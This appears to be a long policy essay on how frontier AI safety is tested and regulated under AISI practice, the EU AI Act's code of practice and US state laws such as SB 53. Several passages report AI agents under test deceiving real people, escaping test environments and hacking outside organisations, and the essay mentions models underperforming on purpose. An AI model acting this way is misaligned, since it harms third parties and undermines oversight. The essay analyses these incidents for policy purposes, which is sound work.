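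Of the ten runs, nine were among the 43 that used Anthropic's Mythos 5, and one was among the 35 that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, so the share for Mythos 5, about a fifth, is not a reliable estimate of how often it does this. One agent took most of the actions in a single sustained effort, and later agents found and used the accounts and instructions it left behind.

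Nobody had told the agents to deceive anyone. According to AISI, they were pursuing the task persistently and deception was one of the routes they found. In some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that no legitimate solution existed, but agents also deceived people in runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI's early analysis gave "a mixed picture", and the institute could not be certain when the main agent understood that it was acting in the real world, or how far it thought it was in a fictional scenario. The distinction matters because an agent that mistakes real people for part of an exercise needs a better-designed exercise, while one that knowingly deceives real people is a much more serious problem.

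### Tests that need safety rules of their own

AISI deliberately gave the agents internet access and switched off the developers' cyber filters, as many evaluators did. A real attacker would have internet access, and a test with the filters on would have measured the filters as well as the model. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and concedes that it did not reassess it soon enough as models improved.

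The activity began on 25 July. The institute's general security monitoring caught it on 28 July, and staff contained it within about an hour. Until then, much of the protection came from cautious strangers, such as the maintainer who rejected the code and a member of the public who opened a suspicious file in an isolated environment.

CyberScoop reports that the case followed incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which agents were also trying to solve a challenge. METR has investigated the agents' behavior in the OpenAI incident, which involved the AI platform Hugging Face. AISI stresses that its own agents did not break out of a sealed environment, because it had left them with internet access. That makes the accident less impressive as hacking, but it reflects worse on the testers because a stricter setup would probably have prevented it.

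AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests and promised three changes. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) reports that all three are complete. Staff must now justify internet access instead of granting it by default, and they monitor the riskiest cyber tests as they run. They also now design tests on the assumption that a capable model may go beyond its instructions. By 1 October, about two months after the incident, AISI could resume most of its testing.

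The network's document, finished the same month as the incident, would not have prevented it. Tests of agents are outside its scope, and it recommends switching off internet access to stop models from looking up the answers. Good elicitation also conflicts with containment, because an attacker's tools are tested most realistically when they work on real targets. A testing standard would have to specify how far a laboratory may risk other people's security to make its tests realistic.

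### The case that the science is to blame

These problems are a strong reason to think the standards are vague in good faith. To enforce a limit, a regulator needs a measurement that gives comparable results across laboratories and predicts what happens outside them. Frontier AI has few such measurements, and some are getting worse as models improve. A precise rule based on a bad measurement could also do more harm than a vague one. Developers would train their models to pass, the test would stop distinguishing between models, and the public would trust a meaningless certificate.

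Government and industry both describe limits on how well AI safety can be demonstrated. In 2024 AISI considered the science "too nascent" for an independent evaluation to certify that a system is safe. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, called the measurement of AI safety "relatively immature" in an *Issue Brief* that year. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Ideally this would be a safety case, a full argument from evidence about the risk, as used in other safety-critical industries. But OpenAI treats that as an "aspirational north star", because each new level of capability brings complexity that is hard to foresee.

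The testing institutes are the best evidence for this explanation. They have expertise, privileged access and no product to protect, yet they have not agreed on a single threshold. They are not entirely neutral, because they answer to governments that want their economies to use AI, and their network's stated aim is to support "trusted adoption". Better tests would not automatically lead to firmer rules. Tiedrich (2026), in *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, expects that even once evaluations mature, some jurisdictions might require them while others leave them voluntary.

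### What a rule could require now

The immature science explains why nobody can certify a frontier model as safe, but not why a developer is allowed to keep its test methods secret. Several useful requirements could be set without solving the problems above. The wording in this table is invented, but most of the ideas come from the institutes or from researchers.

| Subject | A rule that someone could check today | What it would leave unsolved |
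|---|---|---|
| Reporting | State the model version, tools, budget, number of attempts and whether safeguards were on | Whether the testers tried hard enough |
| Reproducibility | Let an approved outside team rerun the test, or stop citing it as proof of safety | Whether the test measures the right thing |
| Secure testing | Give no agent internet access without a written reason and live monitoring | How much realism the test loses |
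| Decisions | Publish, before testing, the result that would require stronger safeguards | Whether that result is the right one |

Reporting is the easiest part to make mandatory because the network's members have already written down most of what a report should contain. A legislature would mainly have to change "should" to "must" and name someone to check. One objection is that some details are dangerous to publish. In ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, Canada's institute says evaluators should share enough information for readers to understand and trust a result. According to AISI, the Canadian institute would still let evaluators withhold items such as biological or cyber test data. Another objection is that a small laboratory may not be able to afford every check. France's institute suggests starting from the decision that the test will inform and running light tests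 first.

Companies' secrets and dangerous data make safety tests harder to replicate. Vishwarupe and colleagues observe that the safety claims with the largest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. They cite an index in which companies averaged 40 out of 100 for transparency in 2025 and no major developer adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with test questions. A model that has already seen the questions can score well without having the ability being tested.

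Their proposal for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has three tiers. Authors would normally publish everything others need to rerun the evaluation. If publication would be dangerous, they would show the material to a confidential panel or approved auditors, and readers could treat the claim as strong but qualified. If even that is impossible, authors could keep the material secret and still mention the claim, but they could not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold or fit for release.

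A company could avoid the conference's rule by publishing elsewhere, as many already do. A regulator could apply the same principle to release decisions, and companies would not be able to avoid it that way. METR used a weaker form of the principle when it assessed Anthropic, by keeping the right to disclose whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material.

AISI tightened its controls in about two months without first working out what the agents had believed, which suggests that the obstacle to secure testing was not scientific. Laboratories would still disagree about when internet access is worth the risk, but a rule could at least require them to record their decision.

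Stating in advance which test result would be decisive comes closest to setting a real limit. Gupta and colleagues did this for biological weapons, and AISI intended to do it for every threshold it identified. The first choice of result would often be wrong, but if the developer had to publish it before testing, outsiders could see when the developer changed it.

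## The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union has turned some of this advice into law. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, requires companies that develop the largest models to evaluate them, reduce their risks, secure them and report serious incidents. The Act gives little detail on how to do this. A code of practice published in July 2025 adds much more, including a 40-page chapter on safety and security, but still leaves each company to decide how much risk is acceptable.

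### How the Act reaches the largest models

The encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* gives two training-compute thresholds for the Act's duties. Developers that train a model with more than 10²³ FLOP and put it on the EU market have transparency and copyright duties. If the model was trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the law presumes that it poses "systemic risk", its term for large-scale harm specific to the most capable models, and the safety duties apply too. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can also designate a model trained with less compute as posing systemic risk if it is comparably capable.

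The legal definition behind this trigger is relative because it covers capabilities that "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that hundreds of models could pass 10²⁵ FLOP within a few years. They asked the Commission to update the threshold, consider measures other than compute, or let companies contest the presumption quickly.

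The duties began in August 2025. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance.

The code is a voluntary way to show compliance with these binding duties, and a company can refuse to sign it and show compliance some other way. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the code is not "conclusive evidence of compliance". In principle, a company could follow it and still break the law.

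### The drafters and the signatories

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, which took nine months. One of them, Markus Anderljung, had co-written a paper on setting numerical risk thresholds the year before, so the drafters knew what a firmer limit would look like.

The code's drafters wanted both to add detail and to simplify the text. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) concentrated on clarifying the text, adding "essential details" and making the demands proportionate. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also added details, but was meant to streamline and simplify the code too. In their final statement, the drafters mention feedback from companies, civil society and independent experts, "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, but they don't identify who wanted which changes.

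Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI signed the code in 2025. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. The objection about legal uncertainty is partly about vagueness, because a company that cannot tell what "appropriate" means cannot tell whether it will be fined.

### What the code fixes and what it leaves open

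Before releasing a model, a signatory has to identify its risks, describe how each could lead to harm, test the model, and estimate how likely and severe the harm would be. It then decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the process.

| Step | What the code fixes | What the company decides |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the risks | Four risks that every signatory must assess | Which other risks are systemic |
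| Estimating them | An estimate of probability and severity for each | Whether to use numbers: estimates may be "quantitative, semi-quantitative, and/or qualitative" |
| Risk tiers | Measurable, based on capabilities, with at least one the model has not reached | Where each tier lies: the tiers must be "appropriate" |
| Safety margin | Must allow for weak tests, later improvements and failing safeguards | Its size: "appropriate for the systemic risk" |
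| Evaluations | State-of-the-art methods and elicitation | Which tests to run and which score is too high |
| Outside evaluators | Required, with two exceptions | Which evaluators to use and how much weight to give their findings |
| Safeguards | Must hold up against deliberate attack | How well: "sufficiently robust" |
| Security | A minimum type of attacker and a list of measures | Which stronger attackers to plan for |
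| Reports | Contents and deadlines | The argument that the risk is acceptable |

The four compulsory risks are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Anthropic left persuasive AI out of its own 2025 policy because it considered the subject too poorly understood, but as a signatory it has to assess manipulation. The drafters settled the list despite the immature science, which may have made the descriptions looser. For example, the weapons risk includes "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" without defining "significantly".

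A company can estimate a risk simply by rating it "moderate" or "critical". The drafters also give "X-Y%" by "X-Y EUR damage" as an example of a numerical estimate.

### Two companies that could both comply

A signatory's central decision is whether a risk is acceptable. The signatory must define its risk tiers, explain how it uses them, and justify why using them keeps the risk acceptable. It may go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable. This obligation is firm, but like the similar promise in the Seoul pledges, it depends on a limit the company sets for itself.

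Suppose two companies have equally capable models. Each finds that its model raises novices' scores on a set of weapons-related tasks by a factor of 1.8.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Next risk tier begins at | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Safety margin | 20% | 10% |
| Must act at | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| Result for a model at 1.8 | More safeguards before release | Release as it is |

Both companies have a margin and a measurable tier that their model has not reached. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, could object that Company B's justification is weak, but the code contains no figure that would show Company B was wrong.

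The code's definitions are also vague. Its glossary defines "appropriate" as "suitable and necessary to achieve the intended purpose" of assessing or reducing systemic risk, whether through best practice, the state of the art or something more advanced. "Best practice" means what is "accepted amongst providers" of general-purpose AI models as working best, so the companies help define the term through their own practices.

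Much of the chapter requires at least the "state of the art", which by definition goes beyond best practice. A company could not defend a poor test by pointing out that its rivals' tests are just as poor. This rule improves methods over time without anyone having to rewrite the code. It doesn't help set the limit on acceptable risk, because a company can run state-of-the-art tests and still choose a lax risk tier.

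CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, acknowledges that companies choose their own tolerance for risk, but argues that fixing it in advance stops them from adjusting it when a release is near. This constraint is real but weaker than it sounds, because a company may update its framework if it logs how and why, and gives the AI Office the unredacted new version within five business days of approving it. The Office would then know that a limit had changed, even if the public did not.

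### Rules for testing

The testing rules are much more specific. A company's tests must bring out at least as much of a model's ability as the relevant attackers could, and must guard against models that deliberately underperform. Testers need access to the version with the fewest safeguards, and the code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company must send the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, or more if the Office asks. Government testing institutes have so far only recommended this kind of reporting.

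Outside evaluators must also test the model, and they must not depend on the company financially. A company can go without them if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty. After release, the company must give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings for more than 30 business days.

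The other exception is for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" when compared with a reference model. The new model must score no higher than the reference on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way for it to cause harm. This is one of the few concrete comparisons in the chapter, but the reference can be any model that was on the market before the code came out, as long as the company knows it well and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. Nobody had to show that those older models met the code's safety requirements. The newest models score far above those of mid-2025, so companies can't use the older models as references for them. But any model that passes the full process, under its developer's own risk tiers, can become a reference for the next one.

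### An attacker with a million euros

The chapter is most exact about theft. Each company sets a "Security Goal", which specifies the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". According to the glossary, the latter are roughly as capable as ten experienced cybersecurity professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation. They already have major infrastructure for cyberattacks but no access to the target.

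The chapter also lists measures such as encrypting stored weights with 256-bit encryption and checking at least every six months who can access them. A company can replace a listed measure with another that achieves the same objective. It must decide for itself whether to defend against a foreign intelligence service, which would have far more than €1 million to spend.

One explanation for the difference is that computer security is an older field than AI safety, so the drafters had more knowledge to draw on. That probably explains the encryption standard, but not the €1 million or the ten professionals, which are round numbers that somebody chose because the rule needed them. The drafters could also have chosen a round number for acceptable risk, but it would have been harder to defend. An attacker's budget is a technical assumption, whereas an acceptable yearly chance of mass death is a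 judgment about what risk Europeans should accept. Nine appointed experts had little standing to make that judgment, and the legislators who had the standing had left the matter open in the Act.

### Reports that arrive with the model

By the time a model goes on the market, the company must give the AI Office a report with "a detailed justification" for why its risks are acceptable, the conditions under which that justification would fail, and the evaluation results. Only national security laws can justify redactions. The company must normally update the report for its most capable models every six months. It has to publish a summary of the report only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk.

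This gives the regulator far more than the public gets from most companies' voluntary policies. But a company can send the report as late as the day of release, and if it is acting in good faith, it may send most of it up to 15 business days after that. The code does not make a company wait for the Office's approval before release, whereas the FAA has to certify an airliner's design before the plane can enter service.

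For serious incidents, the first report is due soon after the company learns that its model was involved:

| Incident | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

Soares (2026) reports in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to submit a required report after its models escaped a test in May 2026 and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service.

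### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission could not enforce these duties until 2 August 2026. It can now demand information, evaluate models itself, restrict or recall them in the EU, and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A lawyer quoted by The Next Web points out that refusing a request for information or blocking an evaluation "is finable on its own". The Commission can therefore fine a company for either one without anyone having to establish what "appropriate" means.

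The AI Office needs staff and access to models to use these powers. Fortune (2026) reported that the Office was adding 38 staff to monitor AI companies. The code's drafters had wanted 100 people in the Office's safety unit alone. The Office and its outside evaluators also struggled for months to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. In September, the EU's cybersecurity agency began testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

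The first big case came days before the Act's enforcement powers took effect. In July OpenAI disclosed that its models had left a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had attacked three organisations during tests. The Next Web reported that Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog".

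Both companies handed over documents voluntarily. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, relays a report that the AI Office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Among other things, the Office asked whether the companies run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

On 4 December, Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission was more cautious, saying that it had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

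### Whether the Act covers a test

The companies may have a strong defence in Article 2(8) of the Act. As quoted by Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, the article excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model before its developer places it on the market or puts it into service. The exclusion is meant to support innovation and respect the freedom of science, according to Future of Life Institute's *Recital 25*. The recital extends it to product-oriented testing, so a company doesn't lose the exclusion merely because it plans to sell the model.

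The Commission reads the Act more broadly. It told Soares that the duties apply to a model "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". The code also covers development before release, but it is voluntary, and commitments made under it cannot extend the Act's scope.

Suppose a company tests a model on Monday, releases it on Wednesday and repeats the test on Friday. An escape would harm its victims equally on either test day, but if it happens on Monday, the company can argue that this was testing before release. That argument is much weaker on Friday, because the model is already on the market.

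Internal use complicates this further. Apollo Research argues that the Act can apply once a company deploys a system internally, and that the exclusion covers only activity before any deployment. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, likewise warns companies not to assume that a model they never release is out of scope. The Commission would have a better case if a company's engineers were already using the model in their daily work when it escaped.

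Article 2(8) also has its own exception, for testing "in real world conditions". The Act defines such testing as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside the laboratory. That definition poorly fits an accident in which a model breaks into a real company, even though the model has acted in the real world.

Bloomberg's sources suggested that the incidents could instead count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. The company's fault would then be misjudging what its model might do, and the escape would be evidence of that. The Commission's complaint about the missing RubyGems report seems to rest on a similar view, since OpenAI could hardly owe a report on an activity that the Act did not cover.

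Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher quoted by Soares, sees no clear consensus. He points out that the Act is product legislation, built around the moment a product goes on the market. That design works much better for products that do little harm before they are sold than for a model that can attack outsiders during development. On the wording alone, the companies seem to have the better argument for a model that nobody had yet released or put to use, and the Commission for one already in use.

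### What enforcement could fill in

The Commission has said it has "everything in place" to enforce safeguards. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, was less sure. He told Soares that a company could respond to a restriction by saying it had fixed the problem or switched to another model. He wanted regulators to specify which measures they can require, such as cutting off a model's internet access until the company has dealt with the safety problem.

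An investigation could produce that kind of detail. The code lists "sandboxes around models", closed environments for running them, among its security measures, but it doesn't specify how strong a sandbox must be. If the Commission ruled that OpenAI's sandbox was too weak and published its reasons, other companies would learn something about the minimum. A few such decisions could turn "appropriate" into a usable rule about containment without an amendment to the code.

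This method is slow, and it usually starts after something has gone wrong. A company might also settle before the Commission has to explain its reasoning. The current cases can mostly clarify safeguards and risk assessment. To clarify acceptable risk, the Commission would have to reject a company's risk tier as too lax even though the company had followed every step of the code. It would then need to tell the company which tier would have been strict enough.

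## California's frontier AI law and the state laws modelled on it

California regulates many of the same companies as the EU, but with a much shorter law. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a first attempt, SB 1047, in 2024 and signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), took effect in January 2026. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it or risk a state fine, but each developer decides what to commit to in its framework.

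### Numbers for size and harm

SB 53 applies to anyone who trains, or starts training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large frontier developers", whose revenue, combined with that of their affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous year.

The legislature expected these definitions to become outdated. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates every year, starting by 1 January 2027, and should aim for definitions that someone other than the developer can verify. SB 53 does not require any agency to recommend a limit on risk.

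The law also defines a "catastrophic risk" in numbers. It is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
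- carried out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. Ten separate incidents with 40 casualties each would not count either, although together they would harm 400 people.

These figures specify how severe an event must be, but a risk threshold also needs a probability, and SB 53 doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as "material". The law also doesn't prohibit a company from releasing a model that poses a catastrophic risk, as long as the company has described how it manages such risks and follows that description.

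### What a framework has to contain

A large developer's framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and the risks of models it uses only internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of them, so a company that seldom uses outside assessors could probably comply on that subject by saying so.

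When the company releases a model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and their results, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule the company chooses. SB 53 is clearer about internal use than the EU's AI Act.

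A company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. No clause clearly prevents it from raising a threshold, releasing a model the next day that would have crossed the old threshold, and explaining the change a few weeks later. Outsiders might well notice, because the company would have to publish its test results with the model and the law forbids materially misleading statements.

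Only the state's Attorney General can seek a fine, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law classes as large, and far less for the leading ones. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish basic information about their models, but the section on fines doesn't mention these developers.

### Incidents that do not count

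A developer must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

Four kinds of event qualify. Three require actual harm: death or injury after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, death or injury after loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception doesn't count if it happens during a test designed to provoke it.

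This definition leaves out a lot of hacking. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the state said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, thinks Newsom should have signed the original one. The EU's code, by comparison, requires a report on any serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone was hurt.

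The whistleblower rules have a similar gap, because they protect only "covered employees", whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish these employees for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If an employee sues and shows that the disclosure contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have acted the same way anyway. This protection is strong, but an engineer who trains models and notices a danger has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, attributes the narrow eligibility to late amendments.

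### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, before SB 53 became law. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated changes before signing it that December, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copies most of its definitions and duties from SB 53, often word for word.

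Illinois followed with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the act's audit requirement as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 1 January 2028 |
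| Scope | More than 10²⁶ operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Same | Same |
| Trigger for safeguards | Thresholds the company chooses | Same | Same |
| Acceptable risk | No limit | No limit | No limit |
| Safeguards | Company describes its approach | Company describes "in detail" how it handles them | As in California |
| Evidence | Summaries of risk assessments; incident reports within 15 days | Same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | Same summaries, in machine-readable form; incident reports within 72 hours |
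| Checking | Attorney General can sue | Attorney General can sue; a new state office can write rules | Attorney General can sue; independent audit every year |
| Highest fine per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for repeats | Same as New York |

The laws differ mostly in what evidence they require and how compliance is checked. New York's new office, part of the state's financial regulator, can add reporting and publication requirements that serve "safety and transparency". It could use that power to demand more exact frameworks, but it would have a weaker legal basis for setting a limit on acceptable risk, because the Act it implements is almost entirely about disclosure.

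### What an Illinois auditor would judge against

From 2028, a large developer in Illinois must hire an independent auditor every year to report whether it has "substantially complied" with the Act's section on frameworks. In practice, the auditor checks whether the framework covers all ten subjects, whether the company published the required documents, and whether it did what its framework promised. Any competent person could check the first two from a list, but the third depends on how the company worded its promises.

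The Illinois Act also requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In finance, auditing standards cover how an auditor plans the work, gathers evidence and stays independent. The auditor checks the company's books against separate accounting standards, which determine what counts as revenue or profit. Frontier AI has no settled equivalent of those accounting standards.

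For example, two companies might each release a model that raises novices' scores on a weapons-related test by a factor of 2.1. The first company's framework prohibits releasing any model above 2.0, so the auditor must report a deviation. The second company has promised "appropriate safeguards" and has minutes of a meeting where managers decided that its safeguards were appropriate. The auditor would probably find that the second company had complied.

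An audit on these terms would still catch a company that promised tests and skipped them. The auditor can see unredacted documents, must assess the company's internal controls, and must not have a financial interest in the company or a fee that depends on the result. However, the company can forbid the auditor from taking notes or making copies, and it can redact the report before giving it to the state.

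California may supply the missing criteria. A California State Assembly committee analysis describes a version of another bill, SB 813, that would create a state commission to develop and publish AI safety standards. Newsom has since signed SB 813. If a commission published exact standards, an auditor could check a company against standards the company had not written itself.

### Prescribing actions or requiring a plan

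Regulators had to choose between prescriptive and management-based rules long before AI. A prescriptive rule specifies what a firm must do, such as fitting a certain type of valve or inspecting it every six months. A management-based rule requires the firm to identify its own hazards, write a plan for controlling them and carry it out. Prescriptive rules are easy to check and work well when firms are alike and the hazards are familiar. Management-based rules suit industries where each site is different and the firm understands its equipment better than any inspector.

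Britain moved its offshore oil industry from the first approach towards the second after a fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people in 1988. Each operator now has to make a "safety case" for its own installation, and the regulator must accept it before work can start. British law also sets a general goal of reducing risks as far as is reasonably practicable.

SB 53 is a management-based law without either of those features. No official approves a framework, and the law sets no goal the framework must achieve. The legislature's introductory findings mention developers "taking due care" in proportion to foreseeable risks, but none of the duties that follow requires it. Management-based regulation is a respectable model for frontier AI, but the precedent doesn't justify everything California left out.

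### The case for flexibility

The fullest defence of California's approach is *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank. The paper starts from the "evidence dilemma", in which lawmakers who act early may entrench rules that don't work, while those who wait for proof may leave society exposed to a serious danger.

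SB 53 is meant to ease the dilemma by producing evidence. Because companies hold much of the technical expertise, the law leaves them to design their own practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* had already called this principle "trust but verify". The evidence would then support stricter rules. Singer and colleagues write that SB 53 "will not, and should not, be the final chapter". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* similarly describes California as starting with structured transparency and building the evidence for later regulation without halting the technology's development.

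Recent experience supports much of the argument for keeping the law's requirements general. If California had written a particular test into law in 2025, the best models might already be too capable for it to measure, as happened with METR's original set of tasks, and only the legislature could have replaced it. A prescriptive law would also have had to adopt the companies' existing methods, since nobody else had better ones, and might have given the companies a reason to stop improving them.

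SB 53's definition of an incident is another example. The legislature wrote it in 2025, and it did not cover the 2026 break-in that alarmed the state most. But because the definition was exact, the state could tell that the break-in fell outside it, and legislators could see what to amend. If SB 53 had required reports of "serious" incidents, OpenAI and the state might have spent months arguing about whether the break-in was serious.

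The argument is strongest for safeguards and tests, because experience can show which ones work. It is weaker for acceptable risk, which is a value judgement that evidence alone can't settle.

Several contributors to the Carnegie report have since joined organizations with a stake in the subject. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar moved to Anthropic and Dean Ball, an adviser, to OpenAI, while Michael Chen joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives reports under SB 53. The report's argument doesn't depend on who makes it, but the people who understand this law best often go on to work for the companies it regulates or the state that administers it.

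Scientific uncertainty also can't explain every weak point in these laws. The size of a fine and which employees can safely report a danger do not depend on how well anyone can test a model. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that legislators weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* notes that New York's amendment cut the highest fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, which brought them closer to California's.

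Illinois required audits without waiting for more evidence. Its Senate passed the bill 52 to 5 and its House passed it 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. Both voted in May 2026, before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

### Does the law reward vague promises?

The simplest objection to all three laws is that a company can comply by promising very little. Another is that legally requiring companies to follow their own policies makes exact promises riskier than vague ones. A lapse like Anthropic's three-day testing delay could now bring a fine, but a company that had promised only to test "regularly" would have no violation to report.

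The effect grows with the number of promises. If a company makes 20 exact promises and has a 95% chance of keeping each one in a given year, its chance of a year without a violation is

0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

It should expect about one violation a year. A rival with 20 vague promises would have almost none, even if it behaved identically. The $1 million fine is a weak incentive for a company with billions in revenue. A public lawsuit over a broken safety promise would hurt it much more by damaging its reputation, so a cautious lawyer would probably recommend words like "appropriate".

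Enforcement is another concern. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argues that the state would have to rely on "media reports, whistleblower tips, and suspicions of the California Attorney General". SB 53 does give officials the companies' own summaries and incident reports, but it provides for no routine inspections that would reveal whether a company had broken its promises. The audits in Illinois address this objection, but not the one about vague wording.

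Defenders of these laws can reply that some companies signed the Seoul pledges without then publishing a framework on time, and that large developers covered by SB 53 no longer have that option. A framework must address all ten subjects, and omitting one is a violation. Even a company with a vague policy may not make materially misleading statements about its risks, although the law excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. Regulators can also ask for more over time. Singer and colleagues list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices California still has to make in implementing the law.

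These replies show that the laws make it harder for a company to stay silent or lie, but do less to reduce vagueness unless regulators use their discretion to insist on detail. New York's law looks best suited to that, because it requires companies to describe their practices "in detail" and is backed by an office that can write rules.

### The first year

The plan to gather evidence first has produced little official evidence so far. California will publish its first summary of incident reports in 2027, with the companies' names removed. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests, so the public can't yet tell how many, if any, the state has received.

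The frameworks are public, and companies have continued to loosen as well as tighten them. When Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause in February 2026, SB 53 required it to publish its reasons but gave the state no power to reject them. Anthropic had already been explaining such changes for years, so its explanation can't be credited mainly to the law.

The Hugging Face break-in changed opinions more than the reporting system did. In August OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*. In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules. LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) describes this as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed.

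Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation of OpenAI the same month and then issued a subpoena, according to Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*. In November he sued the company, blaming the hack on its lack of safeguards, as LAist's *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack* (2026) reports. SB 53 doesn't change a developer's duties under other laws, so a court could decide whether OpenAI's safeguards were good enough, which SB 53 leaves to the company.

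Two days after that report, the state published recommendations for a stricter law. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) recommends that the state, "not companies themselves", set baseline standards for all AI developers. Companies would undergo independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI to design its own successors.

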